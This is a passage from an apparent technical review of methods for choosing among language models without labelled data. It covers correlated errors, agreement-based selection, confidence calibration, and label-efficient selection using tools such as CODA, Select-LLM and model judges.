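In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured shared errors among 38 language models on ten benchmarks, including school mathematics, graduate-level science and questions that invite common misconceptions. Each model answered every question five times. For each pair of models, Tieman and Markou computed how often both gave the same wrong answer, as a share of all combinations of their answers in which at least one model was wrong.

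In the example with accuracies of 80% and 70%, this share is 0.02/0.44 = 4.5% with independent errors and 0.20/0.30 = 67% when the errors coincide. Some sharing is due to chance, especially on questions with one tempting wrong answer. They therefore estimated the expected share from the two models' error rates and from how often the other 36 models, when wrong, picked the same answer. The corrected measure is

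κ = (observed share − expected share) / (1 − expected share).

It is 0 in the independent case and 0.65 in the coinciding one, if the wrong options tempt the other models equally.

Tieman and Markou then tested whether a pair's answers to 100 open-ended prompts could predict κ on the benchmarks. Similarity of meaning, as measured by embeddings, did not predict κ. Average κ was 0.141 for the pairs with the most similar answers and 0.139 for those with the least similar, so models that write about different things can still fail on the same questions.

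A measure based on file compression did better. It uses the space saved by compressing two models' answers together, after correcting for savings due to the frequencies of individual characters. Average κ fell from 0.167 for the pairs with the most shared structure to 0.086 for those with the least. A user could apply this measure to pick a more varied set of models, but even the most varied pairs shared more wrong answers than expected by chance. The partial rank correlation between difference on this measure and κ was also modest, at −0.22, after controlling for similarity of meaning and the models' accuracy.

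### Agreement with models and agreement with readers

When a task has no correct answer, the relevant comparison is with what users want. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) studied which sentences people and models consider important. The human data came from highlights that readers had made for their own purposes in 120 web documents. Eighteen language models ranked the sentences in the same documents, and the researchers kept each model's top fifth.

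Readers and models both tend to pick sentences in certain positions, so the researchers subtracted the overlap expected from position and length, then divided the rest by the number of sentences picked. The median over all 153 pairs of models was 0.093, compared with 0.040 for two readers. In a document of typical length, where each party picks 14 sentences, two models share about 1.3 more sentences than expected, and two readers share about 0.6 more.

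For GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, which come from different companies, the figure was 0.203. The smallest models agreed with each other about as much as readers agreed with each other. No model agreed with readers detectably more than another reader would.

These results suggest that choosing the model that agrees most with the others would reflect a consensus that readers only partly share. That consensus may still be informative about weaker models. Average agreement between two models rose from 0.056 for models from 2024 to 0.178 for those from 2026, and agreement with readers rose almost as fast. But agreement with readers stopped rising once it matched the agreement between readers, while agreement between models kept rising. Among the strongest candidates, higher agreement with other models may therefore be a poor guide to which one readers would prefer.

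The size of the gap depends on how sentences were selected. The models submitted their top choices, but for readers who had highlighted many sentences, the researchers drew a random subset. When they drew random subsets of the models' choices too, the gap halved. The researchers could not verify that readers never saw one another's highlights. Both work for Glasp, which makes a web highlighter.

Other evidence suggests that models are converging only in some respects. Qiu and colleagues compared models released between 2024 and 2026 on 25 measures of content, wording, structure and style. The distance between models changed significantly on 21 measures and grew on 14 of those. Models had moved closer in overall meaning but further apart in details such as wording and how they open and close a response. Whether two models appear to agree therefore depends partly on which features the user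 compares.

### Smoothie: estimating quality from distances

The best evidence for selecting language models by agreement comes from *SMOOTHIE* (Guha, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The method needs only the candidate models' answers to the target prompts, without labels or source data. It embeds each answer together with its prompt, using SentenceBERT (all-mpnet-base-v2).

Smoothie assumes that each prompt has an unknown true answer with embedding z. A candidate's embedding equals z plus an error that averages zero and is independent of the other candidates' errors. The expected squared distance between two candidates is then the sum of their expected squared errors:

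E‖λ_i − λ_j‖² = E‖λ_i − z‖² + E‖λ_j − z‖²,

where λ_i is the embedding of candidate i's answer. The left-hand side is measurable without labels. Three candidates give three such equations with three unknowns, and the solution for the first is

E‖λ_1 − z‖² = ½ (δ_12 + δ_13 − δ_23),

where δ_ij is the average squared distance between candidates i and j. A smaller squared error means a higher quality score. With more than three candidates, Smoothie averages each candidate's scores over all pairs of the others.

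Suppose the true squared errors are 0.2 for the first candidate and 0.4 for each of the other two. If the errors are independent, the distances are δ_12 = 0.6, δ_13 = 0.6 and δ_23 = 0.8. The formula gives ½ (0.6 + 0.6 − 0.8) = 0.2 for the first candidate and 0.4 for each of the others, which match the true errors.

If the second and third candidates share most of their errors, so that δ_23 is only 0.2, the formula gives 0.5 for the first candidate and 0.1 for each of the others, and Smoothie picks one of the worse models. With three candidates, it always picks the one whose answers are closest to the others' on average, so it has the same weakness as simple agreement. Smoothie also assumes a single true answer, which is a strong assumption for open-ended prompts because it treats a good answer that differs from the rest as an error.

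### How well Smoothie chose

Guha and colleagues tested Smoothie on seven tasks, including summarisation, question answering and turning data records into sentences. They used one group of four models with about three billion parameters each and one group of five with about seven billion. Smoothie picked the best model in 9 of the 14 combinations of task and group, whereas random choice would pick it in about three. The average rank correlation between Smoothie's scores and the models' true performance was 0.72.

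They also compared it with choosing the model that scored highest on 50 labelled examples. The table shows three of the seven tasks. The first two are scored by accuracy, and the third by overlap with a reference text.

| Task | Model size | Random choice | Smoothie | 50 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD) | 3 billion | 59.6 | 60.7 | 66.4 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 3 billion | 32.7 | 32.1 | 38.7 |
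| Sentences from data (WebNLG) | 3 billion | 23.4 | 30.7 | 30.3 |
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD) | 7 billion | 67.9 | 76.2 | 74.0 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 7 billion | 59.3 | 68.3 | 65.8 |
| Sentences from data (WebNLG) | 7 billion | 44.1 | 45.9 | 48.3 |

Smoothie beat selection using the 50 labels on four of the seven tasks with the smaller models and on five with the larger ones. On trivia questions, Smoothie did well with the larger models, which were right more than half the time on average. With the smaller models, which were right only a third of the time, it did slightly worse than a random choice. The best small model must have scored at least 38.7, so the selection regret was at least 6.6 points. One would expect this pattern if agreement favours the majority and the majority is usually wrong.

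On AlpacaEval, a collection of open-ended instructions, Smoothie chose among five models in each of ten trials, and in eight it picked the one with the highest win rate against GPT-4's answers. Its rank correlation was lower here, at 0.46, so it was better at finding the top model than at ordering all five. It also found the best of 11 models on another instruction-following collection and the best of three on school mathematics problems.

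These results are encouraging for text without a fixed list of answers, and they measure selection directly, which most studies of agreement do not. But the candidates varied in quality, which makes the best one easier to find than if they were closely matched. The 50 labels also came from the same datasets as the test prompts, so the comparison does not show how Smoothie would do against source validation after a shift. Smoothie might do better there, because a shift can make source labels a less reliable guide and Smoothie does not use them. It might also do worse, because a shift could make the candidates' errors more alike.

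### Agreement between checkpoints

Agreement can also help choose among checkpoints from one fine-tuning run. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested a simple rule on tasks with short answers:

1. Have every checkpoint answer each validation prompt, and put the answers into a standard form.
2. Find the most common answer to each prompt.
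3. Keep the checkpoint that gives the most common answer most often.

The rule uses the validation prompts but not their labels. The usual alternative, validation loss, measures how improbable the reference answers are under the checkpoint. A lower loss does not always mean more correct answers, because the loss covers every token of the reference text, while the task score depends only on the final answer.

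They applied the rules to 60 runs on mathematics problems, with about 300 validation examples per run, and measured accuracy on separate test questions. They then repeated the comparison with 12 new runs on commonsense questions, using 1,024 validation questions. The table gives differences in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Task and rule | Compared with validation loss | Compared with the last checkpoint |
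|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, agreement | +0.85 (0.36 to 1.40) | +0.15 (−0.08 to 0.37) |
| Mathematics, labelled accuracy | +0.71 (0.25 to 1.22) | +0.01 (−0.33 to 0.35) |
| Commonsense, agreement | +1.08 (0.50 to 1.50) | +0.12 (−0.03 to 0.28) |
| Commonsense, labelled accuracy | +1.05 (0.47 to 1.39) | +0.09 (−0.06 to 0.22) |

Choosing checkpoints by agreement worked about as well as choosing them by accuracy on labelled examples, even though agreement needs no labels. But neither method was clearly better than keeping the last checkpoint. On the mathematics problems, the checkpoints chosen by validation loss were 0.70 points worse than the last one, which accounts for most of agreement's 0.85-point lead over validation loss.

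Chang and colleagues also checked whether the gains carry over to new questions. They split the test questions in half, chose a checkpoint by agreement on one half, and compared it with the last checkpoint on both halves. The chosen checkpoint scored 0.28 points higher on the half used to choose it and 0.03 points lower on the other. A user with a fixed batch of prompts could get a small gain on that batch, but should not expect it on later prompts.

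The study did not test a shifted target. Under a shift, checkpoints from one run are likely to share errors, because each is trained further from the one before. If most of them rely on a shortcut that fails on the target, the rule will give a low score to an early checkpoint that has not yet learned the shortcut.

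## Confidence of language models in generated text

A classifier's average confidence can estimate its accuracy because each class probability refers to a complete answer. A language model gives probabilities only for the next token, not a probability that the whole answer is good.

### The probability of a text

Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of a complete text:

P(t | x) = P(t_1 | x) × P(t_2 | x, t_1) × … × P(t_n | x, t_1, …, t_(n−1)),

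where x is the prompt and t_1 to t_n are the tokens. This is the chance that the model writes exactly this text, which is a poor measure of whether the text is right.

A text's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so it falls with length. If every token has a probability of 0.98, a 100-token text has a probability of 13% and a 400-token text 0.03%, even if both are correct. Different wordings of the same answer also split the probability between them, so with 50 equally likely wordings each has at most 2%. A stock phrase such as "it depends on many factors", on the other hand, may be very likely but useless. Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only*, likewise warn that the likelihood of a text may not reflect its reliability.

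The usual correction for length is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, P(t | x)^(1/n). This can reverse the ranking of two answers. A five-token answer with a probability of 0.80 per token has a total probability of 33%, and a 40-token answer with 0.95 per token has 13%. The geometric mean ranks the longer answer first, even though its total probability is lower.

It isn't clear which version is better. Fu, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data*, tried both and got better results without the correction. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, generally got better results with the correction on mathematics problems, particularly where answers varied in length.

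### Four substitutes

Researchers therefore use other measures of confidence, and these refer to different events.

| Measure | What it needs | What the number refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | A prompt asking the model for a number | The answer is correct, according to the model's own text |
| P(True) | The probability of the token "Yes" when the prompt asks whether the answer is correct | The answer is correct, according to the model's next-token probabilities |
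| Sample consistency | Several answers to the same prompt and a rule for when two match | Another sample would give the same answer |
| Entropy over meanings | Several answers and a way to group them by meaning | No event; it measures how widely the meanings vary |

Entropy over meanings is often called semantic entropy. If the samples are grouped by meaning and a share q_c of them falls in group c, the entropy is −Σ q_c log q_c. A common rule puts two texts in the same group if each one follows from the other, which a second model can check. If eight of ten samples share a meaning, the entropy is 0.50 when the other two share a second meaning and 0.64 when they differ from each other, though the largest group has 80% of the samples in both cases.

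*Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) distinguishes scores that correlate with correctness from estimates of the probability of being correct. Entropy is a score that correlates with correctness, so it can help separate more reliable answers from less reliable ones, but its average is not an estimate of accuracy.

Consistency is the probability that a model repeats its answer, not the probability that the answer is right. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 70% of the time and the same wrong answer 30% of the time. Two sampled answers match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%. If the model instead gives the right answer 30% of the time and the wrong one 70% of the time, accuracy drops from 70% to 30% but consistency stays at 58%. Agreement between retrained copies of a classifier has the same weakness.

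*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates the chance that one particular response is right from the chance that the model would answer the question correctly if sampled again. If 60% of a model's samples for a question are right, the ideal confidence for the question is 0.6, while the ideal confidence for a single response is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Scoring the 0.6 against single responses gives an average squared error of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, even though 0.6 is exactly the model's chance of answering correctly. Either kind of confidence can be averaged to estimate a model's accuracy if it is calibrated. Confidence for the question can take less compute to estimate, because some methods don't require the model to write an answer.

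### Calibration needs a definition of correct

Calibration compares confidence with how often answers are correct, so it works only for answers that are right or wrong. Ulmer and colleagues tested their method on question answering partly because correctness is comparatively easy to check there.

A grade of 7 out of 10 rates a summary's quality, not its probability of being correct. Setting a pass mark can turn grades into a yes-or-no event, but the confidence is then calibrated only for that mark, and which model is better can depend on the mark chosen.

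| | Graded 6 or higher | Graded 7 or higher | Graded 8 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate P | 90% | 60% | 20% |
| Candidate Q | 75% | 65% | 40% |

In this invented example, an average confidence of 0.6 for P would be right for a pass mark of 7, too low for 6 and far too high for 8. P is the better candidate at a pass mark of 6, and Q is better at 7 and 8. Quality can also include accuracy, completeness and tone, and a single grade depends on how much weight the scorer gives each.

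Fu and colleagues faced a simpler version of this problem. They scored free-text answers by F1, which ranges from 0 to 1, but measured confidence by log probability, which is never above zero. Average confidence therefore could not estimate the F1 score, so they used it only for multiple-choice questions.

### Why raw confidences are not comparable between models

After learning to predict text, most language models go through post-training, in which developers train them further on instructions, human preferences or automatically checked answers. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) cites several earlier studies in which post-training tended to make reasoning models overconfident.

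Suppose a model's favoured answer is right on 60% of questions. If post-training raises the probability of that answer from 60% to 95% on every question, the model's samples become much more consistent, but the favoured answer is still right on only 60% of questions. Developers post-train their models in different ways, so a gap in confidence between two candidate models may come from the training method rather than a difference in accuracy.

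Yang and colleagues measured the calibration of three models on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions that all three rarely answer correctly. They asked each model whether it could answer each question and used the probability of "Yes" as its confidence. The mean squared error of this confidence was 0.04 for Olmo-3-7B and 0.60 for both Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. With accuracy so low, these errors imply an average confidence of at most about 25% for Olmo and more than 50% for the other two. A user could learn little about the models' accuracy from this large gap in confidence.

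The problem can reverse the ranking of two models. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, had two models write programs and then answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether each program was correct. They also ran every program on a set of tests. The table gives the share of each model's programs that the model itself judged correct and the share that passed the tests.

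| Programming problems | Qwen3-Coder-30B: accepted | Qwen3-Coder-30B: passed | gpt-oss-20b: accepted | gpt-oss-20b: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 58.3% | 55.3% | 44.6% | 80.4% |
| BigCodeBench | 71.7% | 40.2% | 42.6% | 45.8% |
| LiveCodeBench subset, Python | 44.1% | 41.7% | 37.6% | 76.8% |
| LiveCodeBench subset, C++ | 32.5% | 24.0% | 35.1% | 68.4% |
| LiveCodeBench subset, Java | 31.2% | 37.5% | 38.6% | 59.8% |

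gpt-oss-20b wrote more programs that passed in every row, but Qwen3-Coder accepted more of its own in three of the five. Choosing by acceptance rate would give a selection regret of 25 points on LiveCodeBench and 6 on BigCodeBench. Part of the cause may be that gpt-oss is a reasoning model and had to judge its programs without reasoning first. Campos and colleagues collected these figures to describe their data and did not set out to compare the models.

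### Calibrating with pairs of answers

Zollo and colleagues propose a way to correct confidence without labels, which they call Binary Agreement for Self-consistency Calibration. In its simplest form, it has four steps:

1. Sample two answers to each of several hundred prompts and record whether they match.
2. Compute a confidence score for the first answer, such as the geometric mean of its token probabilities.
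3. Fit a step function that never decreases and that converts the score into the share of pairs that match.
4. For a new prompt, sample one answer, compute its score and read the corrected confidence off the function.

For example, if 65 of 100 pairs match among prompts with a score near 0.9, the corrected confidence for that score is about 0.65. Many pairs with similar scores give a good estimate, even though a single pair is weak evidence about its prompt. A second version learns a new score from the model's internal activations and then applies the same correction.

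They tested the method with nine reasoning models on mathematics and question answering. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. The next table shows this error in percentage points, for prompts from the same dataset as the calibration prompts and for prompts from a different dataset or in different languages.

| | Mathematics: same dataset | Mathematics: other dataset | Questions: same dataset | Questions: other dataset | Mathematics: other languages |
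|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 10.2 | 10.1 | 29.3 | 29.0 | 13.5 |
| Stated confidence | 13.5 | 13.5 | 40.1 | 39.8 | 17.5 |
| Corrected token probabilities | 4.5 | 14.0 | 9.4 | 18.0 | 8.1 |
| Corrected learned score | 4.6 | 9.5 | 11.9 | 15.7 | 7.6 |
| Consistency over 100 samples | 3.7 | 3.5 | 14.4 | 14.1 | 4.5 |

The correction worked well within a dataset but lost much of its benefit across datasets, while the learned score transferred better. On mathematics, token probabilities corrected on one dataset had a larger error on the other dataset than uncorrected probabilities did. Zollo and colleagues suggest that the relation between token probability and agreement differs between datasets.

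The method needs no labels, so a user who has target prompts can avoid this shift by sampling the pairs on those prompts. With enough prompts, the corrected confidence is then guaranteed to match the model's consistency on the target, but not its correctness. On factual questions, even consistency over 100 samples was off by about 14 points with or without a shift, so more sampling would not fix the problem.

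The calibration error limits the error in estimated accuracy, because the gap between average confidence and accuracy can't be larger than the average gap within groups. A limit of 9 points is too loose to choose between candidates that differ by only a few points. An error shared by all candidates would not change their ranking, but the errors of uncorrected measures grew as accuracy fell. Token probabilities were also overconfident throughout, so weak models would tend to get the most inflated estimates. If a candidate with 80% accuracy has an average confidence of 85% and one with 60% accuracy has 82%, the estimated gap is 3 points instead of 20. The corrected confidences had similar errors at all levels of accuracy, which is promising for selection, but Zollo and colleagues did not test whether they rank models correctly.

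### Which signals of code correctness survive a shift

Program code is useful for studying confidence because running tests shows whether each program works. Campos and colleagues compared several ways to predict the result without running the code. One was the probability of "Yes" described above, a form of P(True) that needs no labels. Another was a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled programs to predict correctness from the model's internal activations.

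They then changed either the programming language or the benchmark. LiveCodeBench contains algorithm puzzles, and BigCodeBench contains practical tasks that use software libraries. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct program gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model and signal | Same language | Other language | LiveCodeBench | Trained on LiveCodeBench, tested on BigCodeBench |
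|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, probability of "Yes" | 0.759 | 0.755 | 0.815 | 0.650 |
| Qwen3-Coder, probe | 0.878 | 0.790 | 0.844 | 0.656 |
| gpt-oss, probability of "Yes" | 0.696 | 0.691 | 0.723 | 0.648 |
| gpt-oss, probe | 0.859 | 0.693 | 0.793 | 0.575 |

When the language changed, the probability of "Yes" performed almost as well as before, but the probe lost most of its lead. Even when Campos and colleagues set up the methods on BigCodeBench itself, the probability of "Yes" reached only about 0.65 for both models, and the probes reached 0.69 and 0.65, so the lower figures on BigCodeBench are mostly not due to poor transfer.

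*Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern outside code. The average log probability of an answer's tokens did at least as well as trained predictors on familiar queries, and much better when the queries changed. Training the language model itself may still help. *CALIBER* (2026) trains a model to give one confidence before it reasons and another afterwards, which reduced calibration error on two unfamiliar question sets. But a user choosing among finished models usually can't retrain them this way.

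These AUROC values overstate how useful the signals are for selection, because a score can raise its AUROC by being higher on easy problems than on hard ones, even if it doesn't separate good programs from bad ones for the same problem. When Campos and colleagues compared only programs written for the same problem, every method's AUROC after a change of language fell to between 0.58 and 0.64. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe given only the problem did about as well within the same language as one given both the problem and the program (0.891 and 0.886).

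They conclude that the signals are better for deciding which problems need checking than for choosing among programs. The same limit probably applies to choosing among models, because all candidates are given the same target problems, and a score that mainly reflects how hard those problems are gives little information about which candidate solves more of them.

Agreement between samples did not help consistently either. EigenScore, for example, measures how similar a model's internal activations are across several programs for the same problem. Its AUROC for predicting whether Qwen3-Coder would solve a LiveCodeBench problem was 0.504, compared with 0.877 for the average probability of "Yes".

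### Choosing checkpoints by their hardest questions

Nguyen and colleagues found a use for confidence that avoids comparing it between models. They chose among checkpoints from reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers to training problems and receives a reward for correct ones. Their method scores a checkpoint as follows:

1. Take the training problems from the 100 steps before the checkpoint, with the eight answers the model wrote to each.
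2. Rank the problems by the average negative log probability per token of those answers, so that the ones where the model was least confident come first.
3. Keep the top few per cent and average their rewards.

The method selects the checkpoint with the highest average reward on the problems it keeps. With eight problems per step, 100 steps cover 800 problems, and keeping 3% leaves 24. Confidence is used only to choose those problems, while the rewards measure whether the answers were right. The training log already contains both confidence and rewards, so scoring a checkpoint takes almost no extra compute.

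They trained three small models on each of three mathematics datasets and tested the chosen checkpoints on four other collections, ranging from school competitions to Olympiad problems. This gave 12 combinations of model and test per training dataset. The method was best or tied for best in 6, 9 and 5 of them, compared with 4, 2 and 3 for the runner-up. For one of the three training datasets, ordinary source validation, which chooses by reward on held-out problems from the training dataset, was never best.

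This is direct evidence that confidence can improve selection under a shift, although individual results varied. For Qwen3-0.6B trained on GSM-symbolic, a set of altered school problems, the checkpoint chosen by confidence scored 56.7% on a 2023 school competition, compared with 52.5% for the one chosen by source validation. On the Olympiad problems, the scores were 24.4% and 25.1%. The standard deviations over three training runs were between 1.4 and 4.7 points, so these differences could be due to chance.

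The evidence is also limited to models with at most about a billion parameters. Nguyen and colleagues used accuracy on MATH-500, one of the four tests, to choose what share of problems to keep, so the comparison used some target labels. The method also needs a program that can check the training answers, and a user can't apply it to finished models without their training logs.

### What thresholded confidence would need

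Thresholded confidence estimates accuracy as the share of target answers with confidence above a cutoff. It looks like a good candidate for language models because it uses only the order of each model's scores, so the estimate would stay the same if post-training raised a model's confidence everywhere without changing that order.

The method needs a source accuracy to match, so someone must grade each candidate's source answers as right or wrong. An average score does not work in place of that accuracy. Suppose every source summary scores 0.7 out of 1. A confidence cutoff can still put 30% of the summaries below it, but those summaries are no worse than the rest. If 50% of target summaries fall below the same cutoff, the estimate drops to 0.5 even if they all still score 0.7.

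It also needs a score that means the same on source and target. The probability of the whole text does not meet this requirement when answer lengths differ between the two. At 0.98 per token, a 100-token source answer has a probability of 13% and a 200-token target answer 1.8%, so the first is above a 5% cutoff and the second is below it, whatever their quality. The geometric mean of the token probabilities removes this direct effect of length, but it still rises without any gain in accuracy if target answers contain more predictable boilerplate.

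Consistency avoids both problems when answers are short, but with few samples it can take only a few values. With ten samples, for example, 55% of source answers might score above one cutoff and 68% above the next, so no cutoff would match a source accuracy of 62%. For open-ended prompts, good answers can differ in meaning, so a low score does not indicate an error.

A change in the mix of prompts can make a cutoff unreliable too. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) studied systems that answer multiple-choice questions only when confidence passes a cutoff. The cutoff is set using a labelled dataset so that the error rate stays below a limit. When the mix of question groups changed moderately, the error rate within a group exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials.

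Cutoffs can transfer better for long factual texts, where a scorer can check individual claims. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) set cutoffs on one collection of such texts, LongFact, and applied them to another, FactScore. The trade-off between errors and information kept was worse on FactScore than on LongFact, but error rates still roughly matched the intended levels. This result supports using a cutoff to control factual errors, but does not show that a cutoff can rank models on overall quality.

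Fu and colleagues tried thresholded confidence on language models as a baseline for their own method. They record the distribution of a language model's confidence on each of many labelled datasets, then train a second model to predict the language model's score from that distribution. The second model can learn how confidence relates to accuracy for a particular language model, so the two don't have to be on the same scale. They tested the method on multiple-choice and short free-text questions, with four language models and 91 datasets.

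It beat all the baselines, including thresholding, in 8 of 12 settings, but no method was reliable in every setting. On average, it was about as accurate as grading 40 target answers. For a model with 70% accuracy, an estimate from 40 graded answers has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Such an estimate could distinguish a good candidate from a very poor one, but not two candidates with similar accuracy.

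## Choosing language models with few labels or a model as judge

On average, Fu and colleagues' label-free estimates were about as accurate as estimates from grading 40 target answers. A user who can get 40 answers graded may prefer to do that, since correct target labels require no assumption about the shift. The same number of grades is more useful if the user picks the prompts that best separate the candidates. If human graders cost too much, another language model can grade the answers, but its errors can then determine which candidate is chosen.

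### Why some labels are worth more than others

Suppose again that models A and B make errors independently of each other within the easy items and within the hard items, and that each item has two possible answers. They then disagree on 39% of target inputs, and B is right on 64% of those. Where they agree, a label changes both scores equally, so it does not help rank the models.

With labels on 100 random target inputs, B scores higher about 96% of the time. Finding the inputs where the models disagree needs no labels, and labeling 39 of them would work about as well as labeling the 100 random inputs.

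However, labels chosen this way don't measure overall accuracy. On the disagreements, A scores 36% and B scores 64%, although their target accuracies are 67% and 78%. A user who wants to know whether the winner is good enough also needs labels for some randomly chosen examples.

### CODA: consensus first, then labels

Choosing which inputs to label in order to find the best candidate is called active model selection. CODA, the method that Kay and colleagues proposed for classifiers, works as follows:

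1. Add up the candidates' class probabilities for each target input, and take the class with the highest total as a provisional label.
2. Compare each candidate with the provisional labels to make a first guess at its confusion matrix, which gives the chance of each predicted class for each true class.
3. Use these matrices to compute the probability that each candidate is the most accurate.
4. For each unlabelled input, calculate how much a label would reduce the uncertainty about the best candidate, averaged over the labels it might have.
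5. Ask an expert to label the input with the largest expected reduction, update the matrices and return to step 3.

CODA measures uncertainty by entropy. If two candidates are equally likely to be best, the entropy is 0.69. If a label would make one or the other 90% likely to be best, the entropy would fall to 0.33. One label also provides information about many other inputs. If it shows that a candidate missed a tumour, CODA lowers its estimate of that candidate's accuracy on all tumour scans.

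The provisional labels have the weakness of any consensus, which is that candidates can share errors, but here real labels gradually correct them.

In tests on 26 tasks, CODA found a model within one point of the best more than half the time with fewer than 25 labels, and more than 80% of the time with fewer than 100. The table gives the average selection regret over the first 100 labels, in percentage points, for seven of the tasks.

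| Task | Random labelling | CODA |
|---|---|---|
| Objects, trained on paintings, used on photographs | 3.6 | 0.02 |
| Objects, trained on sketches, used on clip art | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| iWildCam, wildlife photographs | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| FMoW, satellite images | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Camelyon17, tumour slides | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| CivilComments, toxic comments | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| CoLA, a language task | 3.7 | 22.3 |

CODA beat random labelling on 22 of the 26 tasks but lost to it on two of the four tasks from the WILDS benchmark. Kay and colleagues included those four because choosing models by source validation gave a regret of more than one point on them. Random labelling also did reasonably well in all seven rows, with an average regret below four points.

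Kay and colleagues trace the failures on CivilComments and CoLA to unequal class sizes. CODA initially assumes the classes are more balanced than they are. It therefore underrated the best candidate on CivilComments, which was right on 98% of the common class but only 54% of the rare one. On CoLA, after about 70 labels, CODA chose a model that always predicted the same class.

### Select-LLM: the same idea for generated text

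CODA needs a fixed list of classes. Ashury-Tahan and co-authors studied label-efficient selection for text generation in 2024, but only between two candidates. Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, proposed Select-LLM, which handles any number. All candidates first answer every prompt in a pool, and each starts with the same probability of being the best. The method then repeats four steps:

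1. For each unlabelled prompt, compute the average similarity between the candidates' answers, giving more weight to candidates that are more likely to be the best.
2. Pick the prompt with the lowest average and obtain a reference answer for it.
3. Score every candidate's answer against the reference.
4. Multiply each candidate's probability by e^(s/τ), where s is its score and τ is a constant, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

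If two equally likely candidates score 0.8 and 0.5 and τ is 0.5, their probabilities become 65% and 35%. When the budget runs out, the user takes the most probable candidate. Because all candidates start equally likely, the most probable one is always the one with the highest average score so far, so τ affects only which prompts the method picks. Durmazkeser and colleagues set τ without labels, using each answer's average similarity to the other answers as a stand-in for its score.

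Low similarity between answers does not always mean that one is better. Open-ended prompts like the bakery name can have good answers that differ, so the method may use a label on a prompt where the answers can't be ranked by comparing them with the reference.

The experiments used stored outputs from 156 models on 23 datasets, for tasks including mathematics, summarization, translation and image captioning. For each dataset, the researchers drew 1,000 random pools of 200 to 1,000 prompts. Programs scored each answer against a reference by exact match, mathematical equivalence, or similarity of wording or meaning.

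Select-LLM needed fewer labels than the strongest of five other methods to find the best candidate in every pool. The savings ranged from 14.9% on Russian–English translation to 81.8% on XSum, a set of news summaries.

These savings apply when a user wants to be nearly certain of finding the best candidate. With smaller budgets, the results are mixed. The table compares Select-LLM with random labelling at the budgets where Select-LLM found the best candidate in 70%, 90% and 100% of pools. Each figure is the 95th percentile across pools of the gap between the chosen candidate's score and the best score, as a percentage of the best score.

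| Dataset | Select-LLM at 70% | Random at 70% | Select-LLM at 90% | Random at 90% | Random at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 14.40 | 2.40 | 0.60 | 2.20 | 2.00 |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 1.25 | 7.50 | 1.05 | 2.92 | 1.91 |
| News summaries (XSum) | 7.66 | 4.92 | 3.94 | 1.96 | 1.36 |
| Russian–English translation | 1.23 | 1.73 | 0.13 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| Multi-step reasoning (MuSR) | 11.00 | 16.67 | 6.67 | 12.67 | 0.00 |

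On GSM8K, an unlucky user with a small budget would have chosen a much worse model with Select-LLM than with random labels. One likely reason is that Select-LLM starts with the prompts on which the candidates disagree most, and these may be unusual. On XSum, where Select-LLM saved the most labels, random labelling had the smaller gap until the budget was nearly large enough to identify the best model with certainty. Across all datasets and budgets, Select-LLM had the smallest gap of the six methods in 64 of 92 comparisons.

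### How a judge's errors can reverse the order

A model judge is a language model that grades a text or picks the better of two. It can work without a reference answer, which makes it attractive for open-ended prompts. Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues tested an earlier version of their method in *Active Model Selection for Large Language Models* (2025), using a judge to compare each candidate's answer with that of one baseline model. On six benchmarks with 151 models, this version needed up to 58% fewer judgements than other ways of choosing prompts. But each judgement compares only two answers, so with 20 candidates, including the baseline, every chosen prompt needs 19 comparisons. The experiments also treated the judge's verdicts as the truth, so they measure how quickly a user can find the candidate that does best by those verdicts.

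The judge's favourite may not be the best model. Suppose the first candidate writes good texts for 70% of prompts and the second for 66%. The judge passes all good texts, but it also passes 5% of the first candidate's bad texts and 25% of the second's. The scores are then

first candidate: 70 + 0.05 × 30 = 71.5%,
second candidate: 66 + 0.25 × 34 = 74.5%.

A user who trusts the judge picks the second candidate, for a selection regret of 4 points. Judging more prompts makes this wrong choice more certain. The judge would have ranked the candidates correctly if it had passed 25% of the bad texts from each, with scores of 77.5% and 74.5%.

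These uneven errors have several plausible causes. *Instance-level Performance Prediction for Long-form Generation Tasks* (Hsu, Braylan and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that judges can favour their own outputs and those of similar models, and can misjudge answers to questions they cannot solve.

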